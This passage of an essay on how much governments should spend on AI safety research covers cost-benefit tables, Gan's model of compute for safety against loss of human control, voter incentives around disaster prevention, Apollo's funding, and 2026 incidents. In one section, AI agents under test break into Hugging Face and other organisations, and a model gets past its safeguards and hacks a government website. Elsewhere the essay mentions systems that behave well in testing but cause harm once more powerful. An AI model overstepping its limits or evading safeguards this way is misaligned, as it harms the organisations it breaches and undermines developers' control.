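Her estimate is rough. The implied value is higher if officials expected less from the 2022 mission than it achieved, or if the cost of watching the sky should be included. The estimate also reflects what Congress did, which may not be what people want. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities. Still, asteroid defence is one of the few cases in which a government has paid to reduce a risk of extinction, and her estimate provides a low value to compare with the official one.

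The table uses both values. It divides the cost of ten years' spending by the value of 340 million American lives, without discounting, to find the smallest cut in the chance of extinction that would justify the cost.

| Spending a year, for ten years | Cut needed at $10 million a life | Cut needed at $0.75 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.007 percentage points |
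| $10 billion | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| $100 billion | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| $310 billion | 0.09 | 1.2 |

The first row is the outside funding expected in 2026. At the official value of life, a decade of it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 180,000. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would need to believe the research removes about half a per cent of that risk, or about 7% at the asteroid value. That is a modest reduction to expect from a whole field over ten years. Spending $10 billion a year also requires only a modest reduction for anyone who puts the risk near 1%.

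Larger budgets need stronger assumptions. To be justified at the asteroid value, $100 billion a year would have to remove two-fifths of a 1% risk, and $310 billion a year would have to remove more than the entire risk. Counting people in other countries would lower every figure in the table, but the case for several times today's funding is still much stronger than the case for 1% of GDP.

### The risk estimate and other premises

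Jones's 1% is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 of them, and the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari 2023) raises doubts about that survey. (The slides are dated 2023 but respond to Jones's 2025 paper.) Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists known biases in such answers, including overconfidence and the framing of questions. He also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Individual experts differ far more than one would guess from the medians. Chevalier notes that some of their figures are as low as the risk of an asteroid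 impact that might end civilisation, about one in 700,000 a year.

Some economists think a planner with such poor information should choose whatever does best if the worst plausible estimate is right, rather than average the estimates. Lashkari raises this as an alternative to Jones's method. This rule would increase spending if the only doubt were about the size of the danger. But there is as much doubt about whether the research works, and in the worst case it achieves nothing, so the rule doesn't clearly favour a larger budget.

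Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect that pace too. He puts investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's minimum would have matched all of it. A field of a few thousand people couldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars well at short notice, because training and hiring researchers takes years.

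### Present citizens and future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, done on behalf of present citizens, already supports much more effort to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Many other arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which Shulman and Thornley think is the wrong argument for a democratic government. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, can imply that a country should reduce existential risk even if people now alive must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that governments can't base their policy on longtermism because voters would not accept this.

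Their argument suits a budget process better than longtermism does, because a minister can defend the spending as protection for taxpayers. It also limits the spending, since it justifies another billion dollars only if those taxpayers would pay at least that much for the added safety.

Other economists ask whether society should develop the technology at all. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, weighs the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of catastrophe, whereas Jones takes its development as given. In 2024, though, Jones also asked whether to develop it. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for that growth, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also cured diseases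 and halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%, because they face a large risk of dying from disease anyway.

These results strengthen the case for safety research. People who expect large benefits from AI have a reason not to stop it, so they have more reason to fund research that lowers the risk while development continues.

### Starting now or waiting

Jones's model has a single period, so a dollar spent in its first year counts the same as one spent in its last. The model can't show, then, whether a government should start spending now or in ten years.

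Suppose the danger will arrive within the next 30 years, with every year equally likely, and the research takes ten years to mature. If funding starts now, the results are ready in year 10 and are in time if the danger arrives in the following 20 years, a two-in-three chance. If funding starts in ten years, the results are ready in year 20 and the chance falls to one in three. Each year of delay lowers the chance by about 3 percentage points. Even if funding starts now, there is a one-in-three chance that the danger arrives before the results are ready, and then only faster work could help.

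In this example, a government that waited ten years without a disaster would have at most 20 years left, and a programme started then would have an even chance of being in time. The government might take comfort from the quiet years, but if the date of the danger is fixed but unknown, each of those years brings it closer. Under the Ten Year Rule, by contrast, British planners postponed the assumed date of war by a year every year.

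Delaying the spending does harm only if the danger could arrive early. If it could arrive only between 20 and 50 years from now, waiting ten years would do no harm. But informed forecasts of very capable AI start in the late 2020s, so anyone who wants to wait has to be confident that the early dates are wrong.

The best argument for waiting is that researchers will know more later. They will be able to study the systems that pose the danger, while work on today's models may not apply to their successors. In the 30-year example, however, waiting ten years would only match starting now if it doubled the research's chance of success. Faster research alone could not make waiting the better choice, because even if the later researchers finished instantly, their results would arrive in year 10, no earlier than those of a programme that starts now.

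A private funder can also invest its money and spend more later. At 5% a year above inflation, $100 million grows to about $163 million in ten years. Doubling it in that time would require a return of just over 7%, and twice the money probably wouldn't double the chance of success. The case for waiting is weaker for governments, because a legislature that doesn't fund research this year rarely saves the money for later. It usually spends it on something else or borrows less.

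In some growth models, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a richer society should devote more of its resources to safety. This is another reason to spend more later, but it doesn't justify spending nothing today, particularly if AI itself produces both the wealth and the danger.

Waiting has drawbacks besides the risk of being late. Some research has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines which is worth doing next, and extra money later can't speed up all of those steps. Early results also show which approaches fail before anyone spends large sums on them. Some of the research measures the danger itself, so a government that puts off testing for dangerous capabilities until it knows how serious they are may not find out in time.

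Some of the work is more urgent than the rest. Safety funders could follow the British Air Ministry, which developed its new fighters before ordering them in bulk. They could pay now for training, basic methods and tests, and leave the expensive engineering for a particular model until that model exists. They would then need to be able to raise much larger sums quickly.

### Gan's model of compute for safety

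In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan models a much shorter period, the 18 months between an AI system that can take over programming and one that outperforms top human experts. The scarce resource is compute. At the start, a frontier AI company uses 50% of its compute for developing more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Gan asks when the company should move compute to safety research, and from which of the other two uses.

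The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment, the rate of danger is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the risk for each month that a system of a given capability is in use, *k* is the risk of each step to a more capable system, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research adds to *S*, and a larger *S* lowers both risks from then on. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk under two limits. Customers can lose at most a set amount of service, equal to about 2.1 months of normal use in the main case, and no stage of progress can arrive more than 12 months late.

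Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new system arrives, whereas taking it from customers doesn't change when new systems arrive. Slower progress also exposes people to each system for longer and delays the best models for customers. On Gan's numbers, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. It may also leave customers worse off in the end than taking the compute from them directly, depending on what happens to the company's research compute after the 18 months.

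If all of that compute can then serve customers, they lose a great deal from any delay, and taking compute from them during the 18 months does less harm. If none of it can, they lose little from the delay, and some compute should come from capability research too. The answer changes when customers' eventual share of compute passes 63.5%.

Other plausible inputs reverse the result. Capability research becomes the cheaper source in every case if it starts with more than about 64% of compute. Gan estimates from Anthropic's financial statements that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than paying customers. Those uses include free users and internal work as well as research, so research's share could be above or below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers, which Gan assumes rather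 than measures. His paper is therefore weak evidence about whether the compute should come from capability research or from serving customers.

Gan's clearer result is that safety work reduces the risk more when it is done early. In his main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% without extra safety work. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, safety research gets 14.8% of the total throughout and the chance falls to 57.7%. If the company moves the safety work forward, the chance falls to 51.0% for the same loss of service. Under this early programme, safety research starts with more than a third of the company's compute and is back at 5% by the halfway point in capability. When Gan sets the initial chance at 25%, the early programme lowers it to about 14%.

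Early work does better because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger of everything that follows, while knowledge gained in the last month protects only that month. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted to safety early, because the company has less of it then and its models are less useful. Early work would lose its advantage only if safety research became at least three times as productive over the 18 months. That could happen if AI systems took over much of the research, which is a fair argument for waiting.

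The size of the benefit depends on several assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. The same example puts the chance at 40% under a stricter safety regime. Gan chose to treat that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the chance to 40%. He therefore assumes from the start that safety research works well. He also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that a regulator can see and control how the company uses its compute, and that rivals don't respond. In his model, the output of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount. If it depended on the amount, part of the reason for starting early would disappear.

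The model also starts when the dangerous period starts, so its timing result can't be applied directly to a government deciding in 2026 about a danger that might arrive in the 2040s. The first reason for early work, that knowledge protects against everything later, still applies over decades if the knowledge remains useful for later systems. The second reason depends on compute doubling every six months.

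Gan's last exercise is more useful to a government that has to commit money before it knows how well the research will work. He fixed the shares of compute in advance and tested them under 13 assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the fixed shares came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant shares he tested for each assumption. In the other three, the gap reached 5.9 points when all the freed compute could later serve customers. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would have closed that gap, but knowing whether the research was unusually unproductive would not have reduced it.

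## Why governments underfund prevention, and what a shock changes

A finance minister could accept that AI safety research deserves several times its present funding and still leave the increase out of the budget. Ministers also need votes, and prevention gives them little to show voters.

### Why waiting is easier

Governments pay for prevention long before they see the benefits. To fund a new research programme in the next budget, they must cut other spending or raise taxes. If the research takes ten years, the minister who started it will face at least two elections before anyone can use the results, and a successor from another party may take the credit.

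Success is also hard to see. If safety research prevents a disaster, people don't experience what would have happened without it. This makes it hard to tell a programme that worked from one that wasted its money, since a decade may pass without a disaster in either case.

In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of elections in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that the government spends less on preventing disasters than would be good for them, yet they still re-elect it at very high rates.

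Some AI safety research partly avoids the visibility problem. A team that tests a model before release can list the flaws it found, so a minister can cite results within months. Alignment research rarely produces results that are so easy to show.

Research that makes AI systems safer is also a public good: it benefits people in every country, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a £1 billion programme would lower a worldwide risk by an amount worth £50 billion in total to the world's population. Britain has a little under 1% of that population, so its share of the benefit would be about £420 million, and it would lose by paying alone. The United States, with about 4%, would gain £2 billion and should pay even if nobody else did. That gives smaller countries a reason to wait for the Americans.

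A country that funds AI safety research keeps some of the benefit for itself. Its officials learn early what new models can do, and its experts have more influence over international standards. A national testing body provides more of these advantages than published alignment research, which anyone can read.

### What American voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) measured how voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. It combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for almost every American county over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness included flood protection, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year.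 The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

For each county, they related the vote share of the president's party to relief, preparedness and damage over the previous three years, and to the party's share at the election before. They also allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. In their fuller version of the calculation, the effects of spending on the party's vote share, in percentage points, were

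0.454 × ln(relief per person + 1) − 0.136 × ln(preparedness per person + 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person therefore gained the president's party about 0.77 points in that county. At the average level of spending, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

The figure for preparedness is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Based on its standard error, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about +0.07, so if voters rewarded preparedness at all, they rewarded it less than a sixth as strongly as relief. The figure for relief may be biased because governments don't hand out relief at random. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly received more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but a president's team might still have sent money to places where it expected to gain votes.

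Each 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles lowered damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, which gives $7.37 of damage averted per dollar in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than four years, though they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Allowing for these effects, Healy and Malhotra estimate the total at about $15 per dollar.

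The standard error of the $15 estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and governments probably chose the most pressing ones first, so the next dollar would achieve less. But even the bottom of the range is well above the $1 spent. In 2000, spending another dollar per American would have cost $291 million and, at the average return, produced a net saving of about $4 billion.

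Healy and Malhotra's other tests give only limited support to the idea that voters ignore prevention because its benefits come after the next election. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones, and the effects were similar when they counted only the year before the election. But a flood defence built in two years may not face a flood until twenty years later, so these tests don't fully rule out that explanation.

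The form of the spending mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending also went almost entirely to shared projects, and the 0.4% that reached individuals was too little to show whether voters would have rewarded it. AI safety research is shared spending too, since voters don't receive the money directly.

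### Whether voters oppose prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that the county results don't show what voters want. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and people may not reward a policy they like if they never hear about it. Relief follows a disaster already in the news, while a strengthened levee gets little attention.

Gilens and his co-authors surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Prevention still had more support than relief after respondents read arguments for both.

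The survey's respondents also judged four versions of an imaginary governor, which differed in whether the governor had raised spending on prevention or on relief. They read that the governor had paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with higher prevention spending and by 1.5 points with higher relief spending.

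This is good evidence that people value prevention when someone tells them about it and states a cost. It is weaker evidence about real elections, where voters may overlook a prevention budget among everything else a government has done. The samples were also not random. As a check, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums in general. Eleven votes are too few for the difference to mean much, but the results suggest that voters accept specific and sometimes expensive preparedness measures about as often as anything else legislators put to them.

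The studies are therefore compatible if the main obstacle is a lack of information. Politicians may add to this obstacle by misjudging what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey that found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, but Gilens and his co-authors cite evidence that state legislators think their constituents care more about relief. A politician who believes that has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters have little chance to reward it.

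Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, was a rough test of whether publicity wins votes for prevention. It gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere, but they warn that other differences between the places could explain this.

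Public concern about AI is already high. An Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

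These answers are about rules and priorities, and people can give them without accepting higher taxes or cuts to other services. A January 2025 poll, described in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, included a question closer to public funding. It found that 56% wanted Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute in law, which can protect an institute from abolition but doesn't provide a budget. Support for authorisation was 63% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans, with many in both parties unsure. The same poll found 73% in favour of compulsory safety measures and government approval before release.

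The Quinnipiac poll also suggests what voters would want the money to do. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A politician who followed the majority would probably fund defences against hackers and terrorists before alignment research.

### How a shock brings money in, and how it runs out

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a neglected problem to the top of the political agenda. It gives voters the information they lacked and politicians a quick way to earn credit. It can also change the budget procedure, since legislatures often pay for emergencies with one-off sums outside the ordinary limits. The new money then doesn't have to come from another department.

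The harm has to attract a lot of attention. In the county data, ordinary disaster damage didn't noticeably increase preparedness spending, but Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, did. Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. Experts had called California's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, to little effect. In November 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work wouldn't protect.

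Even then, most of the federal money paid for the damage. Relief to the Gulf Coast totaled more than $94.8 billion, about 26 times the amount for flood control.

Concern then faded, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall is too large to be explained by wording alone.

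Long projects are hurt most when attention fades. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a large programme to improve the city's levees, with completion planned for 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

One-off money can pay for research equipment or a short project, but once the money runs out, the laboratory has to find another way to pay salaries. If its regular budget hasn't risen by then, it must either let people go or wait for another emergency to bring new funding.

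### Pandemic preparedness

Malhotra applied the county results to pandemics in an article for Good Authority, a politics site. He argued that politicians' incentives plausibly explain much of why the United States was so poorly equipped for one. The budgets of the past twenty years mostly fit his account.

In November 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa and a few cases in the United States, President Obama asked Congress for about $6.2 billion in emergency funds. Congress approved about $5.4 billion the next month. Part of that money was meant to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks over five years.

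Zika, a virus that causes birth defects, became the next emergency before those five years were over. Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion. Meanwhile, officials moved about $500 million from Ebola to Zika. By early 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, expected the remaining Ebola money to run out and planned to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress then raised the agency's regular budget for this work, which reduced the cut.

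Regular preparedness budgets had been shrinking at home too. Federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies, which began after the attacks of 2001, fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Project BioShield was an exception, with money that Congress set aside ten years in advance.

Covid-19 prompted far more spending, though most of the money went to households, businesses and the immediate response. In September 2021, when Covid was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never approved a programme of that size. In 2025 the federal health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in Covid-era grants, mainly to state and local health departments, and courts blocked some of the cancellations.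 The department also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million.

Fading attention explains only part of the 2025 cuts. The health secretary had long criticised vaccines, and Covid had made public health partisan. A severe shock can therefore leave a field with organised opponents as well as new money. AI safety researchers could face similar opposition if the response to an accident were unpopular.

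### The AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 were candidates for a focusing event. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

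In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A more visible disruption followed on 22 October, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes both events alongside the new British money. A researcher at the security company Calif found the PHP flaw with help from OpenAI's systems, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*.

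These events support different kinds of spending. The test incidents are a direct argument for AI safety research, because AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. The PHP case is mainly an argument for faster repairs and better defences, because the AI system did what the researcher wanted and the danger was that criminals might find and use the same flaw. Yet the public was more likely to notice the PHP case, because websites people used stopped working.

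### Where the British money goes

On 24 October, two days after the PHP shutdowns, the British government announced a package of AI spending for its budget of 28 October. The items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to £621 million.

| Item | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: a new laboratory (£100m), surveillance and countermeasures (£65m) | 165 | 27% |
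| Cyber defence: a National Cyber Shield (£60m) and a centre to find vulnerabilities (£70m) | 130 | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 19% |
| Investment in British AI companies | 60 | 10% |
| Research and procurement for health, care, AI security and safe adoption | 60 | 10% |
| Local partnerships to spread the use of AI | 30 | 5% |
| Research on the economic effects of AI | 23 | 4% |
| Chip design academy | 18 | 3% |
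| Prize for useful AI, starting with health | 15 | 2% |

The total excludes a cyber security centre in Manchester, whose funding is unspecified, according to CNA. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits, more than the government is paying for the whole biosecurity initiative. The laboratory can spend the credits only on those companies' models.

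No item in the package is specifically for alignment research. Money could reach it mainly through the £120 million for AISI, but the Treasury says that sum is for testing, research and technical standards. If AISI spent a quarter of it on alignment (a share chosen only for illustration), the field would receive £30 million, or 5% of the package, which is about as much as the Alignment Project had available in February. Some of the £60 million for research and procurement might also help, although it has to cover hospitals and care as well.

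If testing also counts as AI safety research, so does all the AISI money, and the share rises to 19%. The announcement doesn't include a time period for the £120 million. Over three years, it would be £40 million a year.

The incidents may have contributed to this package, but the evidence is circumstantial. Concern about AI had grown since the summer, and the cyber defence items fit that concern. But governments take months to prepare budgets, so the PHP flaw is unlikely to have led to items of this size in two days. The largest item is for biosecurity, which none of the incidents involved. About a third of the money is for supporting British companies, skills, public services or economic research, which a government could want to do without any scare.

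The allocation more closely matches the government's incentives. Cyber defences and disease surveillance mainly protect people in Britain, and ministers can open a new centre or laboratory before the next election. Alignment research would help every country that uses AI, and its results are harder to display.

### The American accord

The US government responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these terms provides public money for research.

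An accord is attractive after a shock because a president can sign one within weeks, without asking Congress for money. The companies pay for the controls and audits. They may fund more testing as a result, and outside auditors could reveal problems that researchers then study. But the companies decide how much to spend and can stop, so a university or nonprofit laboratory couldn't rely on that money to hire people.

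### Waiting for a warning accident

Some people expect governments to pay for AI safety research once an accident makes the danger obvious. Katrina and Ebola show that governments can find money quickly after a disaster. Congress approved most of Obama's Ebola funding request within about a month. If money is nearly impossible to raise before an accident and easy to raise afterwards, advocates might do better to save their effort until one happens.

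The money might still come too late, because research takes years to mature and a much more dangerous system could follow soon after the accident. There might also be no warning accident, because some of the failures researchers worry about involve systems that behave well in testing and cause serious harm only once they have more power. Small accidents with weaker models might reveal the problem, but nobody can count on that.

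There is also good evidence that a shock draws money towards the kind of threat that caused it. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government spent heavily on grants for firefighters' equipment and training, mostly with terrorism in mind. Total preparedness spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per American between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles. Excluding the firefighting grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. Spending on natural disaster preparedness was therefore at its lowest in Healy and Malhotra's data in the years just before Hurricane Katrina.

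An AI accident could have a similar effect. A government that had just suffered a large cyberattack would probably buy cyber defences, and might cut alignment research to help pay for them. Changing priorities after an accident can be reasonable, because the accident is evidence about which dangers are real. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, gave researchers a reason to study how large groups of agents behave together. But it would be a mistake to assume that the first kind of accident to happen is the most dangerous kind.

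An accident can bring useful money, as Hurricane Katrina did for California's levees. Engineers had identified the weak levees before the storm, so the state had a specific need to put to voters when the flooding in New Orleans made them willing to pay. AI safety researchers could prepare in the same way, with costed proposals and a permanent body able to receive the money. Britain already has such a body in AISI. But someone has to pay for this preparation out of ordinary budgets, before an accident happens.

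## Declared goals and dates in place of a crisis

A government without a crisis can set its own deadline. In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Other American programmes have also tried to raise money without a war, using different kinds of goals. Energy research after the 1973 oil embargo had several goals at once, the search for dangerous asteroids had a legal deadline, and the maintenance of nuclear weapons without test explosions has an annual duty.

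The Congressional Research Service compared Apollo, the Moon programme, with energy research and the Manhattan Project. Costs are in 2008 dollars.

| Programme | Fiscal years | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 (5) | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 (14) | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
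| Energy research, whole period | 1974–2008 (35) | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, best years | 1975–1980 (6) | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Apollo figure is somewhat low. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* includes more of the cost of buildings, salaries and overheads and gives a total of $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, compared with the $19.4 billion used for the table. Even the smallest share in the last column, 0.1% of GDP, would be about $31 billion a year in today's American economy, some 17 times the outside funding for AI safety expected worldwide in 2026.

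In its best years, energy research received as much money a year as Apollo did on average. The Congressional Research Service attributes their different outcomes to how threatened people felt, how clear the goal was, and who would use the technology. In Apollo's case, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would dominate space, anyone could tell whether an astronaut had landed on the Moon, and the government itself was the customer.

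### How Kennedy's date worked

Kennedy could name a date because NASA had already done some of the planning. According to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, that work allowed the agency to tell him in 1961 that a landing was feasible by 1967 if he approved it and Congress funded it. Some American officials also expected the Soviet Union to attempt something spectacular in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of its revolution. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, NASA's head, James Webb, suggested promising a landing by "the end of the decade" instead, which gave the agency two more years to solve problems. The first landing came in July 1969, so NASA would have missed a 1967 deadline.

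When Kennedy gave Congress the date, he also asked for an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years, according to the JFK Library (2020), and warned that it would be better not to start than to start and give up. *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011) reports that NASA's budget then rose by 89%, and by another 101% a year later.

Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline for a moon landing let NASA say what the country would lose if Congress cut its budget. Usually no one can say that when a legislature trims a research budget by a tenth. In the summer of 1963, a House committee cut Kennedy's $5.7 billion request for NASA to $5.2 billion, and the agency expected to lose another $100 million. NASA's administrator, James Webb, could tell the President that a cut of that size put the deadline at risk and ruled out a landing during his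 presidency. Congress still cut the request by about a tenth, though the budget kept growing.

The date also depended on the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which was weakening by then. In late 1962 there was no solid evidence of a Soviet programme to land on the Moon. Kennedy told Webb that November that the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two systems, and that otherwise the spending made no sense because "I'm not that interested in space" (NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes the recording). In a second recording, from September 1963, Kennedy said that unless the Russians did something spectacular, he could defend Apollo only by giving it a military purpose (The Space Review, *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape*, 2011). His Secretary of Defense didn't think Apollo had much military purpose. Two days after that recording, Kennedy suggested to the United Nations that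 the two countries go to the Moon together.

Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 ended most of the argument over Apollo, because the program became his memorial. A White House review that finished a week later found no better option than carrying on, though it might well have reached the same conclusion had he lived. Nobody can plan for such protection, and people who cite Apollo as proof that setting a date works usually don't mention the assassination.

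### Why the money fell before the landing

NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965, and spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing.

One was that engineering projects normally cost the most during design and development, and spending falls as the work moves to building and flying. The Planetary Society argues that Apollo succeeded partly because it had large sums early, when the hard problems were still unsolved.

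The other cause was political. By 1966 many Americans thought the United States had already won the race, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, and President Lyndon Johnson needed money for the Vietnam War and his new social programmes. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, later told The Space Review that the space cuts came out of a fight over a tax increase to pay for the war, in which Congress wanted lower spending in return.

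Apollo lost very little in these cuts. For fiscal year 1968, Congress took $517 million from NASA's request of $5.1 billion. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* records where it fell:

| Part of NASA's request for 1968 | Cut by Congress |
|---|---|
| Apollo | 2% |
| Space science | 22% |
| Apollo Applications, the follow-on programme | 31% |
| Studies of advanced missions | 100% |

A declared date protects funding for the work due by then, but the rest of the field loses money. Apollo's own budget fell before 1969 mostly because its costs naturally declined, while the political cuts fell on science and the programs meant to follow Apollo.

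Once the astronauts had landed, the deadline had no further use. The White House cancelled the last three planned landings, and President Nixon said space spending had to take its place among ordinary national priorities. NASA's share of the federal budget fell to a quarter of its peak. The equipment was hard to reuse because engineers had chosen the designs most likely to meet the date, and few of those designs suited any later mission that Congress would fund.

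Artemis, the current American program to return to the Moon, has the same goal as Apollo but not the same rivalry. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Artemis's funding at a nearly flat $6 billion or so a year since 2017, while Apollo's annual funding rose tenfold within a few years to around $42 billion in today's money.

Apollo also reached a point where more money could not have made it faster. The lunar module, the craft that took astronauts down to the surface, was the last part to be ready, and technical problems rather than a lack of staff held up its designers. NASA kept to the date by testing less. In 1963 a new manager, George Mueller, found that the first landing might slip to 1971. He cut the planned uncrewed test flights of the largest rocket from six to three, and NASA flew only two, a gamble that succeeded. But much of the product of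 AI safety research is testing, so a programme that dropped tests to meet its date would deliver less of what it was set up to produce.

### Energy research after 1973

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 was a real shock, and the United States first responded by setting a target date. In November 1973, President Nixon invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project and called for the country to be able to meet its own energy needs by the end of the decade. President Carter later called the effort the moral equivalent of war, but in 1979 the country imported more oil than it had in 1973.

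Researchers received money, but the goal of "energy independence" gave them no specific technology to build. The programme's goals also conflicted. Coal, for example, is plentiful in the United States but dirty. Success depended on private buyers, who had no reason to adopt a new fuel when oil was cheaper. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body that backed large plants that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices collapsed.

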